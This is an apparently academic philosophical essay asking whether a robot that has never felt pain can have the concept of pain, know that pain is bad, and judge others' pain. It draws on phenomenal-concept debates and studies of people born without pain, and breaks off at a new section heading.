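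Even past experience of a feeling may not be strictly necessary for having the concept of it. Daniel Dennett imagined Swamp Mary, an exact duplicate, formed by chance, of a woman who has tasted lemon. Swamp Mary has never tasted anything, but she can "recall" the taste of lemon and compare it with other tastes, and Dennett says that she has the concept. Balog finds this plausible, and suggests that Swamp Mary can recognise the taste, when she meets it, as the one she had been attributing to other people. An ordinary man who has never tasted lemon can't do that but could learn to, whereas a nonconscious agent couldn't even learn to. So on this view, the agent's problem is that it couldn't recognise pain from the inside, not exactly that it has never felt pain.

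Semler takes the third-personal concept of pain from Balog's later paper, *Acquaintance and the Mind-Body Problem* (2012), and adds that we use this concept for other people's pain. *Phenomenal Concepts* is less helpful to Semler, because it allows people to apply phenomenal concepts to others. Someone who has tasted lemon can think that Sam is now tasting *that*. Someone who watches a friend burn her hand can think about the injury and the likely screaming, but can also think that her friend feels the way she herself felt last week. The robot can have only the first kind of thought. Semler therefore needs to show that the psychological concept would be enough on its own, and can't rely on the claim that people use only that concept for the pain of others.

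Some philosophers, including David Lewis, have tried to do without the second concept. On their view, the word "pain" means a state with the right causes and effects. But then a zombie that screams and snatches its hand off the stove is in pain by definition, and no one could build a robot that worked just like a human but felt nothing. Balog objects that people with headaches don't check what their state is causing before they decide it hurts. Semler, whose argument uses such a zombie, can't accept this view either.

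### One concept, with or without the experience

Ball and Michael Tye deny that phenomenal concepts exist. Ball argues that people can have concepts of experiences in the way Burge's patient has the concept of arthritis, by sharing a word with others and accepting correction. In her room, Mary can believe that ripe tomatoes usually cause experiences of red, and that seeing red is more like seeing black than like hearing a trumpet play middle C. People outside believe these things too, but if their beliefs contained a concept that Mary lacked, she would not be agreeing with them.

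Ball's most persuasive argument is about what Mary can say after she first sees red. She can truly say, "I used to wonder what it's like to see red, but now I know." For this to be true, what she knows now must be what she used to wonder about. Suppose someone had heard of Hesperus, the evening star, but not of Phosphorus, the morning star, and later learned that they are the same planet. She can't truly say that she used to wonder whether Phosphorus was bright, because she had never thought about anything under that name. If seeing red gave Mary a new concept, her remark should be wrong in the same way, but it sounds fine. The argument works just as well for pain. If a woman who had never felt pain had wondered for years what it feels like, and an operation on her nerves then let her feel a stubbed toe, it would be natural to say that she finally had the answer to her question.

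Ball adds that if Mary gained a new concept, she would also gain a great many new beliefs. For example, she would come to believe that what it is like to see red, thought of in the new way, is not a number. It would be odd to count that among her discoveries.

A defender of phenomenal concepts might reply that public words can't express them. Ned Block has argued that "red" can't name the private quality of anyone's experience, since your experience of red things might be like mine of blue things. Ball answers that people can always introduce a new word, as Block himself did when he used "Q" for the way a pain of his felt. Ball then imagines Pain-Mary, who has never felt pain but reads Block, comes to believe that Q is painful, and otherwise defers to Block about Q. If that is the right description of her belief, she has the concept that Block said she couldn't have.

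She might not even need anyone to defer to. Lonely Mary, another of Ball's characters, has worked out all of science by herself. She knows that a certain brain state comes with some experience, and she decides to use "Q" for whatever it is like to be in that state. Alter replies that this isn't the sort of concept at issue. "John's favourite experience" might refer to the same thing, but no one would say that understanding those words means knowing what the experience is like. This seems right, and it shows how easy it is to have thoughts about pain, since the robot can do so with a single definition.

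Tye's argument for the same conclusion is weaker. People sometimes call orange things red and accept correction, so they have the concept of red but understand it only partly. Tye infers that people can have such concepts without having had the experience. Elpidorou, in *Are Phenomenal Concepts Perspectival?*, points out that the people who make these mistakes have all seen colours. Elpidorou imagines Abby, who has seen only blue, green and orange. If she sees something closer to red than to orange and calls it orange, she is applying too broadly a concept she got by seeing orange things. The example doesn't show that she could have got it any other way. Tye also concedes that nobody fully understands the word "red" without grasping what it is like to see red.

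Bénédicte Veillet defends phenomenal concepts against Ball and Tye. As *Anti-individualism and phenomenal content* (2020) describes the dispute, all three agree that a concept can't both require experience and be available to anyone who shares the word. Ball and Tye give up the requirement of experience, while Veillet denies that sharing the word is enough to have a phenomenal concept. On Veillet's view, Pain-Mary would use Block's word without sharing his concept. The paper defends a compromise in which other speakers help determine which phenomenal concept a person has, but only someone with suitable experience can have one.

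Ball admits that an opponent could consistently hold out in this way, just as one could insist that the man with the sore thigh never had the concept of arthritis. But Ball claims the two cases are so alike that anyone who credits him with the concept should credit Mary too. Elpidorou replies that this likeness is what is in dispute. The remark about having wondered seems to favour Ball, since it is about the experience itself and doesn't depend on a comparison with arthritis. Veillet's position makes it harder to explain how someone could ask a question for years and then learn the answer to that same question in one moment.

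### One concept, without mastery

Alter grants for the sake of argument that Mary has the concept in her room, but holds that she can't master it there. He distinguishes between knowing something with mastery of the concepts involved and knowing it without. Josie is an expert chemist, while Joe has heard of atoms and molecules but can't explain what they are. Both may know that water is H2O, but only Josie knows it with mastery. Before her release, Mary knows truths about seeing red without mastery, as Joe knows that water is H2O. When she sees a red rose, she comes to know them with mastery. The robot would know a great many truths about pain, but none with mastery of the concept of pain.

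Ball had already objected that a poor grasp of a concept doesn't normally stop people from learning things by being told. Burge's patient, for instance, learned about arthritis from his doctor. If Mary understands what a reliable source tells her about seeing red, she should be able to learn it too. Alter agrees that she can, but says that she gains knowledge without mastery, and that being told more can't turn it into knowledge with mastery. If a urologist tells the robot that kidney stones are agonising, it knows that they are, but not in the way the urologist's patients do.

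Tye thinks this leaves Mary with nothing to discover. If you say "That's an elm" while relying on other people's knowledge of elms, and say it again after becoming the world's leading authority on them, you know the same thing both times. Alter responds by imagining an ancient Greek philosopher who is told that matter is energy by a source he knows to be reliable, and who later learns the physics from that source. Alter thinks it plausible to say that the philosopher then makes a discovery, even though he already knew, without mastery, that matter is energy.

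In a reply to Alter, Ball argues that no one can discover what he already knew. The Greek philosopher discovers only the truths of physics that nobody had told him before. It would be bizarre for him to say, "I never knew that matter is energy, but now I know." In a botany class, Putnam could learn all about elms, but he couldn't discover that elms are trees. Mary, by contrast, would naturally say that she never knew what it was like to see red. So if Alter is right that she knew all the relevant facts in her room, lack of mastery doesn't explain why her case seems so different from the others.

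Ball is probably right about the word "discover". But Alter has a second defence, which is that Mary makes progress when she comes to grasp an old truth better, whether or not we call that a discovery. An opponent of Semler would need only this claim. People who have just had their first kidney stone do say things like "I knew it was supposed to be bad, but I had no idea," and they seem to mean both halves of the sentence. Alter can explain this by saying that they knew it without mastery.

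Alter doesn't say what the improvement consists in, and there are several candidates. Jackson originally thought Mary learned a new fact. Lewis thought she gained abilities, such as imagining red. Earl Conee, and later Tye, thought she became acquainted with something, roughly as one becomes acquainted with a city by going there. *Acquaintance and Phenomenal Concepts* goes further and holds that conscious experience is itself a kind of knowledge and requires no concepts. On that view, someone who sees puce for the first time can know what it is like without having the concept of puce. A newborn might then know what pain feels like without having the concept of pain, while the robot might have the concept but lack that knowledge. The feel of pain would then not be part of the concept, even for someone who had mastered it.

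### Red apples and sore feet

Semler uses Mary against the view that a blind person lacks the concept of red, and says that participants in these debates seem to assume Mary has the concept before she sees anything red. This is misleading, because "the concept of red" can refer to two different concepts. David Chalmers, in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument*, distinguishes the redness of apples from phenomenal redness, a property of the experiences people have when they look at apples. While still in her room, Mary can certainly think about the redness of apples, though not everyone accepts even this, since Gilbert Harman held that a blind person lacks the full concept of something's being red. But many of the participants think that she gains a concept of the experience when she leaves. Papineau thinks she clearly lacks some concepts of colour experiences before then. Ball and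 Tye had to argue at length against the claim because so many of their colleagues accepted it.

Pain seems more like the experience of seeing red than like a red apple. If so, the agreement that Mary can think about red apples doesn't support the claim that Semler's robot can think about pain. But people also say that they have a pain in the foot, as though the pain were located there, as a blister would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two conflicting threads in the common-sense idea of pain. Kevin Reuter and Justin Sytsma have argued from experiments that ordinary people think of pain as a property of the damaged part of the body, and regard only the *feeling* of pain as mental. If that were the whole everyday concept, the robot could have it as easily as Mary has the concept of a red apple.

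Borg, Fisher and colleagues (2021), in *Pain priors, polyeidism, and predictive power*, argue that the everyday concept of pain has both a mental and a bodily strand, and that people move between them depending on the question. In a pilot study, 70 people recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks rated 60 statements about pain from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers excluded one person who had given almost the same answer throughout, leaving 69. They then reversed some of the scores so that a number above 4 always meant a view of pain as mental and a number below 4 a view of it as bodily.

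People tended to agree that "All pains hurt" (average 5.32), which suggests that they think of pain as a feeling. But they also tended to agree that a person distracted from a pain still has it and just doesn't notice it. The average for that statement was about 5.5 on the original scale (2.52 after reversal), so people agreed about equally strongly with two statements that seem to conflict. Other answers fell nearer the middle. On whether feeling pain means that some part of the body must be damaged, the average was 3.68, slightly on the bodily side, and opinions varied widely. Across all 60 statements, most people's averages were close to the midpoint, though a handful of people leaned consistently towards the mental view and one or two towards the bodily view.

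The researchers present these results as preliminary, and the sample was small. The apparently conflicting answers can also be reconciled. Someone might hold that all pains hurt at some point but not at every moment, or that a feeling can continue while one's attention is elsewhere, as a refrigerator's hum continues when nobody notices it. The ratings also measure beliefs about pain, and people who share a concept can have different beliefs about what falls under it. The study therefore fits both the view that there is one concept of pain, about which people have conflicting beliefs, and the view that the word "pain" stands for two concepts. Balog reports that Papineau has suggested the word is either ambiguous between the phenomenal and psychological concepts or expresses an amalgam of them.

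Even if the everyday concept of pain has a bodily strand, an agent can't judge what it owes others by that strand alone. On the purely bodily view, a patient with a large wound has a pain even under general anaesthetic, but most people would think it matters a great deal that he doesn't feel it. Conversely, someone with a phantom limb can suffer terribly in a foot that no longer exists. To get these cases right, the robot will also have to think about the felt strand, which it can do by description, as Mary thinks about other people's experiences of red.

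### What becomes of partial possession

Semler claims that the robot has every aspect of the concept of pain but one. If there are two concepts of pain, this is wrong, because the robot has all of the psychological concept and none of the phenomenal one. The fact that nobody fully possesses any concept would then not help Semler, just as someone with no concept of debt isn't excused because bankers don't fully understand debt either. Semler would instead have to argue that a moral agent needs only the psychological concept. Partial possession makes more sense if the ordinary concept combines the two, as Papineau says it may, because the robot would then have one of its two parts.

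On Ball's view, the robot simply has the concept of pain, which is the best result for Semler's claim about possession. But Pain-Mary has the concept too, and she is no better able to avoid hurting people than Putnam was to spare the elms. To show that the robot can avoid hurting people, Semler would have to rely on everything else it knows about pain.

Alter's view fits the spirit of Semler's argument better than the other two views do, though it changes the wording. On this view, the robot possesses the concept of pain and has part, perhaps a large part, of what mastering it involves. It can explain what morphine does and predict who will limp, perhaps better than most people can, but it can't bring to mind how a burn feels. We can't yet tell from that gap alone which moral questions the robot would get wrong.

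## Can someone who has never felt pain know that pain is bad?

Semler's robot knows that causing pain is bad. A human asked how she knows this might say that she once shut her hand in a car door. The robot can't give that answer, and Semler doesn't provide another. The robot needs one because everything else it knows about pain is psychology, such as the fact that people in pain want it to stop, which a torturer also knows.

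"Bad" here means bad in itself, apart from its consequences, though other things may outweigh it. Mitchell, in *Can Evaluativism about Unpleasant Pains meet the Normative Condition?*, isolates this badness by imagining a torturer who drills into your tooth for two minutes. You are too tough to be frightened, and afterwards he repairs the tooth and wipes your memory. Most people would still say something bad happened to you. An agent that objected to pain only because of injury, fear and lost sleep would have no objection to this torture.

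### What a first pain teaches

Kahane (2009), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, argues that someone who feels pain for the first time gains new normative knowledge, meaning knowledge of what is good or bad or of what people have reason to do. The argument is against internalism about practical reasons, the view that a person has a reason to do something only if it would serve a desire she has or would reach by thinking clearly from her existing desires. For an internalist, whether you have a reason to see a dentist depends on whether you want healthy teeth or something else a dentist could help with.

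Kahane's argument against internalism goes roughly like this. A woman who has never felt pain can find out everything about what pain makes people want, including what she would want if she were in pain. If internalism is true, those wants settle what reasons she has, so she can already work out that she should keep her hand off the stove. When she then burns her hand, she seems to learn something new about pain's badness and about why she shouldn't inflict it on others. Internalism can't explain what she has learned, because she already had all the information that matters on that view. Kahane thinks that other subjectivist and constructivist theories, which derive reasons and values from agents' attitudes or choices, face a similar difficulty.

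An internalist could reply that the burn gave the woman a new desire, which she expresses when she says "Now I see!" In *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*, Mørch mentions a reply of this kind, on which the woman gains an ability to prescribe or to express an attitude but doesn't become aware of a new fact. A more thorough sceptic could say that there are no moral facts for her to learn. David Chalmers once remarked that moral facts don't force themselves on us the way experiences do. According to Mørch, Kahane found this odd, because the badness of pain seems to force itself on anyone who feels it.

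If Kahane is right that the woman learns something, there are still two accounts of what she learns. Lee, in *Metaethical Experientialism*, reads Kahane as arguing that people who don't know how pain feels cannot know *that* it is bad. In Mørch's summary, the woman learns *why* it is bad. Lee's version is a much bigger problem for Semler's robot, because the robot only has to know that causing pain is bad.

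Ball's test for what Mary learns when she first sees colour also applies here, and it favours Mørch's version. The woman with the burnt hand could naturally say, "I never knew why people made such a fuss about pain, but now I do." But if she had spent thirty years keeping toddlers away from stoves, it would be very strange for her to say, "I never knew that pain was bad, but now I do."

Mørch's own argument is about why people avoid pain, not why they should. Suppose Maya, who has never felt pain and doesn't know that people avoid it, steps barefoot on a nail. Mørch argues that from this one experience, Maya can predict that she and everyone else will try to avoid the feeling unless they have some other reason to put up with it. She could predict this even if she first felt pain by touching a live wire and held on out of scientific curiosity. In physics, by contrast, scientists need repeated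 observations to discover a law, and when they explain it by a deeper law, someone can always ask why that one holds. Mørch thinks that "because it feels like *this*" leaves no further question about why people avoid pain.

If so, the robot knows that people avoid pain in the way that the rest of us know that masses attract each other. It lacks a final explanation, which is a real gap in its knowledge, but it can still rely on the fact completely, just as engineers can build stable bridges without knowing why there is gravity.

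Lee draws a more direct connection between feeling and value, arguing that anyone who knows what extreme pain feels like is in a position to know that it is bad. Lee invites doubters to heat a skillet for three minutes, press a hand against it for several seconds, and ask whether that experience would be bad for anyone who had it. Lee also imagines a "hedonic invert", whose pains hurt as much as ours but who concludes from how they feel that pain is good. This person seems more confused than someone with eccentric moral opinions. Lee thinks this is because the invert already has what he needs to reach the right answer but draws the opposite conclusion from it.

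Feeling pain is therefore one way to learn that pain is bad. Lee adds that a purely functional concept of pain, which covers only its causes and effects, would arguably not be enough to know *a priori* (roughly, just by thinking about it) that pain is bad. That seems right, because you can't infer that a state is bad just from the idea that injuries cause it and that it makes animals pull away. But the robot doesn't have to know it *a priori*. Lee says only that people who don't know how an experience feels can't learn its value in the way Lee describes, which allows for other ways of learning it.

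Lee also doesn't assume that the badness of pain gives anyone a duty to prevent it, and accepts that many moral conclusions may not follow from facts about experience. A man who knows from his own burns that burns are bad may therefore still need another source to learn that he mustn't burn his neighbour, and the robot may be able to learn it from that source too.

### Is the badness in the feeling?

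Patients with pain asymbolia, a rare condition usually caused by brain damage, say that they feel pain when they are cut or pricked, but it doesn't bother them and they don't react as other people would. *Pain for Ethicists*, from the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, mentions many published cases of patients who, for various reasons, report pain that they don't find unpleasant. Mitchell thinks that asymbolic patients' experiences are not in themselves bad for them. We might worry that a patient's cut will become infected, but we wouldn't pity her for how it feels.

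The known patients had generally felt ordinary pain before their injuries. Someone who had been like them from birth would not learn from her first pain that pain is bad, even if she pressed her hand to Lee's skillet. This is not a counterexample to Lee's thesis, because Lee uses "pain" only for experiences that hurt. But if feeling pain teaches people that it is bad, they must learn this from its unpleasantness, because a pain sensation without unpleasantness would leave someone knowing no more about pain's badness than the robot does.

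Pain may be bad only when we dislike it. Persson (2023), in *Smärtans och lidandets intrinsikala dålighet*, holds that pain is bad in itself provided that we dislike it for its own sake, and points out that a pain can be so faint that we no longer do. Kahane (2009), in *Pain, dislike and experience*, argues that even if pain is bad only when we dislike it, it may still be bad because of how it feels. Dislike would then be necessary for pain to be bad in the way that oxygen is necessary for a match to burn.

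Lee asks us to think of our worst pain and then imagine someone having exactly the same total experience without disliking it. Lee finds this very hard to imagine, and finds it hard to believe that the experience wouldn't be bad for that person. The asymbolic patients aren't counterexamples, since their total experience presumably differs from that of someone in agony.

Other theories try to explain what unpleasantness is. According to desire theories, it is the desire for the sensation, or the whole experience, to stop. David Bain defends evaluativism, the view that an unpleasant pain represents damage to your body as bad for you. If so, asymbolic patients would register the damage but not its badness. Colin Klein and others think pain is more like a command, such as an order to protect an injured ankle.

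These theories don't show that the robot knows what makes pain unpleasant. It can rate damage to its leg as bad for it, and it can obey an internal order to keep weight off the leg. If that is enough for unpleasant pain, the robot is in pain and is no longer an example of an agent that feels nothing. If more is needed, the robot can make the evaluation or obey the order without knowing what makes pain unpleasant.

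Mitchell raises a related problem for evaluativism. I can believe that something in my body, such as a blood clot, is bad for me without the belief itself being bad to have. So it isn't clear why a pain should be bad in itself just because it represents damage as bad. Bain answers that pain is a kind of perception, not a belief, but Mitchell doubts that this solves the problem. A simpler worry is that, on Bain's theory, the evaluation contained in the pain is about the damage. The two-minute torturer repairs the damage, but the pain is still bad. People also take painkillers for headaches they know are harmless. A robot that knew only what pain represents would know that a broken leg is bad for someone, but not that the pain is also bad.

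### Finding out without feeling

The easiest way for the robot to learn that pain is bad is to ask people who have felt it. Many hotels in Southeast Asia ban durians, a fruit with a notorious smell. A receptionist who was born without a sense of smell can know that durians smell bad, because hundreds of guests have complained. She can also know that the hotel bans them for their smell and enforce the ban as well as anyone, though she can't come to understand the reason by smelling one herself.

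The robot is in the same position with pain. Millions of people can tell it that pain is bad because of how it feels, so in one sense it can learn from them why pain is bad. It can't see for itself how a feeling could be enough to make something bad, and this may be what Kahane's woman learns from her burn. But you don't need this sort of insight to know that you mustn't bring a durian into the lobby.

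We can learn that something is bad from other people, though some will object that value can't be learned at second hand. If I say that the oysters at a certain restaurant are foul, you will assume that I have eaten them. But I might know this only because six friends who rarely agree all told me so. I should then say that I had heard it, but I would still know enough not to eat there. Philosophers who distrust moral testimony often deny that it can give us moral understanding, which is different from denying that it can give us knowledge.

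What the robot learns this way can be no more reliable than the people it asks. Lee notes that some philosophers argue that people know by introspection how good or bad their experiences are. If so, the robot would have to rely on people's introspective reports, as psychologists often do. In *Strangers to ourselves*, Delon draws on Nietzsche to argue that the origins of our attitudes to suffering undermine the view that suffering is really bad. If Delon is right, humans don't know that pain is bad either, so the robot couldn't learn it from them, but it would be no worse off than they are.

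A more serious objection is that the robot might not understand the word "bad". Rawlette (2016) argues that we derive the basic content of our normative concepts from feelings such as pleasure and pain. On this view, agony is itself an instance of badness and shows the person feeling it what badness is. If so, telling the robot that pain is bad would be like telling a man blind from birth that blood is red. He can repeat the statement and use it to answer questions, but he may not know what it means.

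If Rawlette is right, Semler's view faces a serious problem, and not only about pain. But people also call blood clots and broken promises bad, and someone can have a clot without feeling anything. The robot could learn that what is bad counts against an action, that people need a good excuse for causing it, and that they should prevent it when they easily can. An agent that reasoned correctly with all these connections would know a great deal about badness. Lee agrees with Rawlette that feeling pain can reveal that it is bad, but doesn't assume that to be bad is simply to be painful. To refute Semler, Rawlette must show both that humans get the concept of badness from their feelings and that there is no other way to get it.

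Instead of asking people's opinion of pain, the robot could also observe what they give up to avoid it. Patients have operations, risk addiction and spend their savings. This shows that they treat pain as bad, but it doesn't by itself show that pain is bad, because people also avoid harmless things. Several airlines have no row 13, for example, but a robot would be wrong to conclude that sitting in row 13 is bad.

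Passengers avoid row 13 because of what they think might happen there, and most would presumably stop if someone convinced them that nothing would. But reassurance doesn't stop people from avoiding pain. Even when they are sure that a headache is harmless and will be gone by morning, they still take aspirin. The robot could describe the two-minute torturer to them and ask how much they would pay to avoid him. If they would still pay a lot after it had ruled out injury, fear and bad memories as reasons, it could reasonably infer that the experience itself was bad.

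How much this inference proves depends on what makes pain bad. If pain is bad simply because people want to be rid of it, then a robot that knows what people want knows both that pain is bad and why. So the robot knows the most if the theories Kahane attacks are true. If Kahane is right that pain is bad because of how it feels, people's desire to be rid of it is only evidence that it is bad. But it is good evidence, and most knowledge about other people rests on evidence of this kind.

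The robot could instead rely on a general moral principle, such as that one shouldn't do to people, without good reason, what they strongly object to. When the woman in Véliz's example complains that the zombie is standing on her foot, this principle requires it to move. To apply the principle, it needs to know only that she objects, and perhaps how strongly, not that pain is bad. But the principle would equally explain what was wrong with painting her front door a colour she hated, so it seems to miss what is special about pain. It also doesn't clearly cover newborns, who can hardly object to anything in this sense. To cover them, the robot needs a principle about suffering itself, such as that no one should cause suffering without a good reason. The robot may be able to learn this by reflection alone if people can, but if people learn it by generalising from their own pains, the robot will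 have to rely on what they tell it.

In most of these ways, the robot depends on beings that feel. If a few animals arrived on a planet inhabited only by nonconscious agents, the inhabitants would have no one to ask about pain, since the animals can't talk. They would notice the animals pulling away from fire, but they would also notice young sunflowers turning towards the sun, and they would have no obvious reason to treat one movement as more important than the other. They might never discover that burning the animals was bad. Semler's robot doesn't face this disadvantage of never having felt anything, because it lives among people who can tell it that pain is bad.

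### Full understanding and enough understanding

*Suffering is bad* (2023) makes a bolder claim about the role of feeling. It holds that anyone who fully understood that another person was suffering, and who took any attitude to that suffering for its own sake, would have to be against it. It argues that the obvious counterexample, a sadist who fully understands his victims' suffering, is impossible. The paper's example is an imagined version of the Roman emperor Caligula who knows exactly how his victims feel and enjoys their suffering more because he understands it so well.

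The argument begins with our own suffering. Each experience of suffering has some overall degree of emotional unpleasantness. Suppose you are grieving and try to welcome your grief just for how it feels. On the paper's account, you value something only if you would feel at least a little warmth towards it under the right conditions. When you value an experience for how it feels, those conditions include having it. But the warmth would make the whole experience slightly less awful, so you would no longer be welcoming the grief you started with. Adding a neutral attitude would also dilute the grief, but being against it would not, because suffering already includes an aversion to itself. You can still value your grief as a sign of love, because then you value it for something other than how it feels.

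The other premise is about what it takes to understand someone else's suffering fully. In the paper's example, Job, the long-suffering man in the Bible, bites into an apple that turns out to be soft and mealy. His friend Eliphaz remembers that texture vividly and thinks, in words, that Job is having an experience of that type. Another friend, Bildad, has the same vivid memory but uses it to represent Job's own experience, much as readers of a biography imagine what its subject went through. Only Bildad represents what is happening to Job experientially, so Eliphaz doesn't fully understand it.

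On these premises, Caligula must have something equally awful in his own mind to understand Job's suffering fully. Once he starts to delight in it, what he has in mind is less awful than what Job is going through, so he no longer fully understands it. He might try to keep the delight and the suffering in separate parts of his mind, but according to the paper, only a part of him would then fully understand.

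This argument is ingenious, but it's hard to believe that it identifies what is wrong with Caligula. Elsewhere the paper describes someone smarting from an insult while enjoying a lollipop, which makes the whole experience less unpleasant. By the same reasoning, a kind nurse enjoying a lollipop can't have the full awfulness of Job's suffering in mind either. She could take the lollipop out, whereas Caligula would have to stop enjoying Job's suffering, but this shows only which feelings can exist together in one mind. To conclude that Caligula has made a mistake, the paper also assumes that something is objectively bad if everyone who fully understood it would be disposed to be against it.

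Even if the whole argument succeeds, it shows only that full understanding would make you oppose suffering, not that you need full understanding to oppose it or to know that you should. In the paper's sense, the robot can't be "against" suffering, because being against something requires a disposition to feel something about it. But the paper allows that a man whom racism leaves completely cold might still sincerely judge that racism is bad. Semler's list requires only a judgement of that kind.

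The paper also sets a very high standard for full understanding. You must be feeling, recalling or imagining pain at that moment, and merely being able to recall it isn't enough. A mother looking for a plaster for her son's cut knee therefore stops fully understanding his pain whenever the search takes up all her attention, though she clearly still knows what she ought to do. The paper concedes that full understanding is "more understanding than we need, for most purposes", and leaves open what morality requires us to do about suffering.

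Atiq's *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue* sets an even higher standard. Knowledge by acquaintance is direct awareness of a thing, as opposed to knowledge of truths about it. You are acquainted with your own headache when you feel it. Atiq argues that people who are indifferent to the suffering of others lack acquaintance with it. If you could feel another person's pain, along with their aversion to it, nothing in the experience would mark the pain as theirs rather than yours. You would therefore be averse to it and have at least some motive to relieve it.

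But no one is acquainted with anyone else's pain, with the possible exception of a pair of conjoined twins whose brains are connected. After they fell while sledging, one said that she had felt her sister's pain but that it hadn't hurt her. Atiq isn't sure what to make of this, but suggests that the connection may not have carried all of the feeling. These twins aside, kind people lack acquaintance with other people's pain just as callous people do, so this lack can't by itself explain why some people care and others don't.

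Atiq answers that empathy imitates acquaintance. A man who feels distress at his friend's pain can help his friend, or he can take a pill that switches off his empathy. If he helps, he shows a kind of intellectual courage by not turning away from something just because it is hard to bear. The robot can't show this courage, since it feels no distress, but it isn't turning away from anything either. Atiq also accepts that without acquaintance we can know many truths about the pain of others, perhaps including truths about its value. In earlier work, Atiq treats the sensation of pain as evidence for the belief that pain is bad, and people can often learn from one kind of evidence what others have learned from another.

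To show that the robot doesn't understand pain well enough to have obligations, an opponent would have to establish something that neither Atiq nor *Suffering is bad* tries to prove. The opponent could show, as Rawlette holds, that an agent without feelings can't have the concept of badness at all. Or they could find a duty that, unlike the duty not to hurt people needlessly, no one could discover without having felt pain, however much other people told them.

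A better candidate for something one can know only by having felt pain is the answer to a hard comparison, such as whether to spare one person an hour of agony or a million people a mild headache. Someone who has had both may find it obvious that the agony matters more, whereas a robot that added up what everyone would pay for relief might choose to cure the headaches. But people who have had both disagree about cases like this, and some would add up the headaches too. If those who would spare the one person are right, they can explain to the robot why they don't think headaches add up in that way. Anyone who thinks the robot must feel pain to know this would have to show that it couldn't learn it from anything they said.

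## Can someone who has never felt pain judge the pain of others?

A nurse with one dose of morphine and two patients has to find out whether each of them is in pain and, if both are, who is worse off. Semler treats this skill as separate from knowing that causing pain counts against an action, since a person might know that and still be poor at reading faces. Nobody can yet test a robot of the kind Semler imagines, but researchers have asked some people who have never felt physical pain to judge how much others were hurting.

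### People born without pain

Congenital insensitivity to pain is extremely rare. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview* (Schon, Parker and Woods, 2018) defines it as an inability from birth to perceive pain, including pain from heat and inflammation. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain and Headache* (2005) describes a 32-year-old shop assistant who has it. As a child she broke her nose and a bone in her arm, and burned herself severely by sitting on a radiator, all without feeling pain. Dentists drilled her teeth without anaesthetic, and she gave birth twice without it.

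*Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger et al., 2006) compared patients with congenital insensitivity to pain with people who feel pain normally. When both groups rated how painful various situations would be from verbal descriptions alone, their ratings did not differ. The patients were also about as ready as the controls to infer pain from facial expressions. Both groups then watched video clips of people getting hurt, without seeing or hearing the victims' reactions. This time the patients' ratings were significantly lower and varied more from one patient to the next, and the patients found the clips less upsetting than the controls did.

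So the patients knew what sorts of things hurt, and they could read a grimace. They had trouble when they had to judge how much an injury hurt from the sight of it alone. They may have had the knowledge to do this but not used it. Someone who sees a door close on a hand can describe it to herself and then recall how much people say that hurts. If the patients had done this with every clip, they might have matched the controls on the clips as well. The experiment can't confirm this, but a robot could follow this procedure every time.

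Some patients did well even on the clips. Danziger's later summary, *Empathie et douleur* (2013), reports that patients with low scores on an empathy questionnaire clearly underrated other people's pain, while those with high scores judged it correctly. Among the controls, empathy made no difference. Semler can point to the high scorers, who judged pain well without having felt it. But the questionnaire measured emotional empathy, roughly how far other people's feelings move you, and the robot isn't moved by anything. An opponent could therefore conclude that people who have never felt pain can judge it well only if other feelings make up for the lack.

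A correlation is not enough to support that conclusion. Patients who care more about others may look more closely, or may have spent years asking their friends what a burn is like, and a robot could do both. The link with empathy also may not be unique to people who cannot feel pain. *Individual Differences and Similarities in the Judgement of Facial Pain* (2020) found that more empathic observers in the ordinary population also gave higher pain ratings to faces.

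Danziger's second study scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 controls while they looked at faces in pain and at injuries such as a finger caught in a pair of shears (Jarrett, 2009, *The empathic powers of those who can’t feel pain*). According to one popular theory, we recognise another person's pain by simulating it in our own pain system, which these patients could hardly do. Danziger told Science News that the team had expected a huge difference between the groups (*I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*). Instead, two regions that researchers associate with pain, the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, responded in both groups.

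Medical Xpress' *I feel your pain* (2009) describes weaker activity in the patients' visual regions, which the researchers took as a sign that the pictures aroused them less. In the patients only, higher empathy scores went with more activity in midline brain regions that help people work out what others feel. Later reviews have stressed different parts of these findings. *The Anatomy of Suffering* cites the patients' blunted responses to other people's pain, while *Pain suffering and the self* (2024) cites the fact that they feel distress at all. Neither finding shows how accurately the patients judged pain, because a brain region can respond strongly to a picture while the person misjudges the pain it shows. Thirteen people is also a very small sample for a correlation between brain activity and questionnaire scores.

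The patients may also have developed unusual ways of coping. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* (2017) raises this possibility and instead studies ordinary people whose pain was dulled by hypnosis. Their brains responded less to other people's pain. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* (2021) reports a different result from a similar test, in which 45 people had a sham painkilling gel put on their right hands. They felt less pain there but rated injuries to other people's right hands as no less painful than injuries to left hands. Everyone in both experiments had felt pain before, so the results bear on whether you need to be sensitive to pain at the moment you judge it, not on whether you need ever to have felt it.

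Many people born with insensitivity to pain do feel some pain at some time in their lives, and presumably all of them have been lonely, frightened or bereaved. Three weeks after her younger brother died in a car crash, the shop assistant developed a headache so intense that she couldn't concentrate at work. It was the only physical pain she had ever felt. Danziger suggested that people with the condition may relate the injuries they see to their own emotional pain. The studies therefore show the effects of lacking one kind of experience, but not of lacking all experience, as the robot does.

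This also limits what Véliz can conclude from the studies. Véliz holds that a moral agent must have felt some pain but not every kind, since someone who has never given birth can still feel for a woman in labour. If "pain" here meant only bodily pain, the shop assistant would not have been a moral agent until she got a headache at about thirty, which is absurd. Véliz should therefore count grief and fear as pain too. But then the patients meet the requirement, and their success in judging pain is no evidence against it.

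A different case comes closer to isolating what a first pain adds. Wheeler, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Case Report*, describe a woman who had never felt pain until she fractured her pelvis, apparently while giving birth. She didn't notice the fractures, but nerve damage left her with a squeezing sensation in her pelvis and electric shocks in her legs. She now says that her hip "hurts", and rates the pain between 0 and 4 out of 10. Four years before the injury, when doctors tested her feet, she had called 48°C "painfully hot" on the right one. She evidently used the word before she had the feeling, though it's hard to know what she meant by it. It would have been interesting to have her rate Danziger's video clips before and after the birth, and to compare the ratings.

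### How well do other people judge pain?

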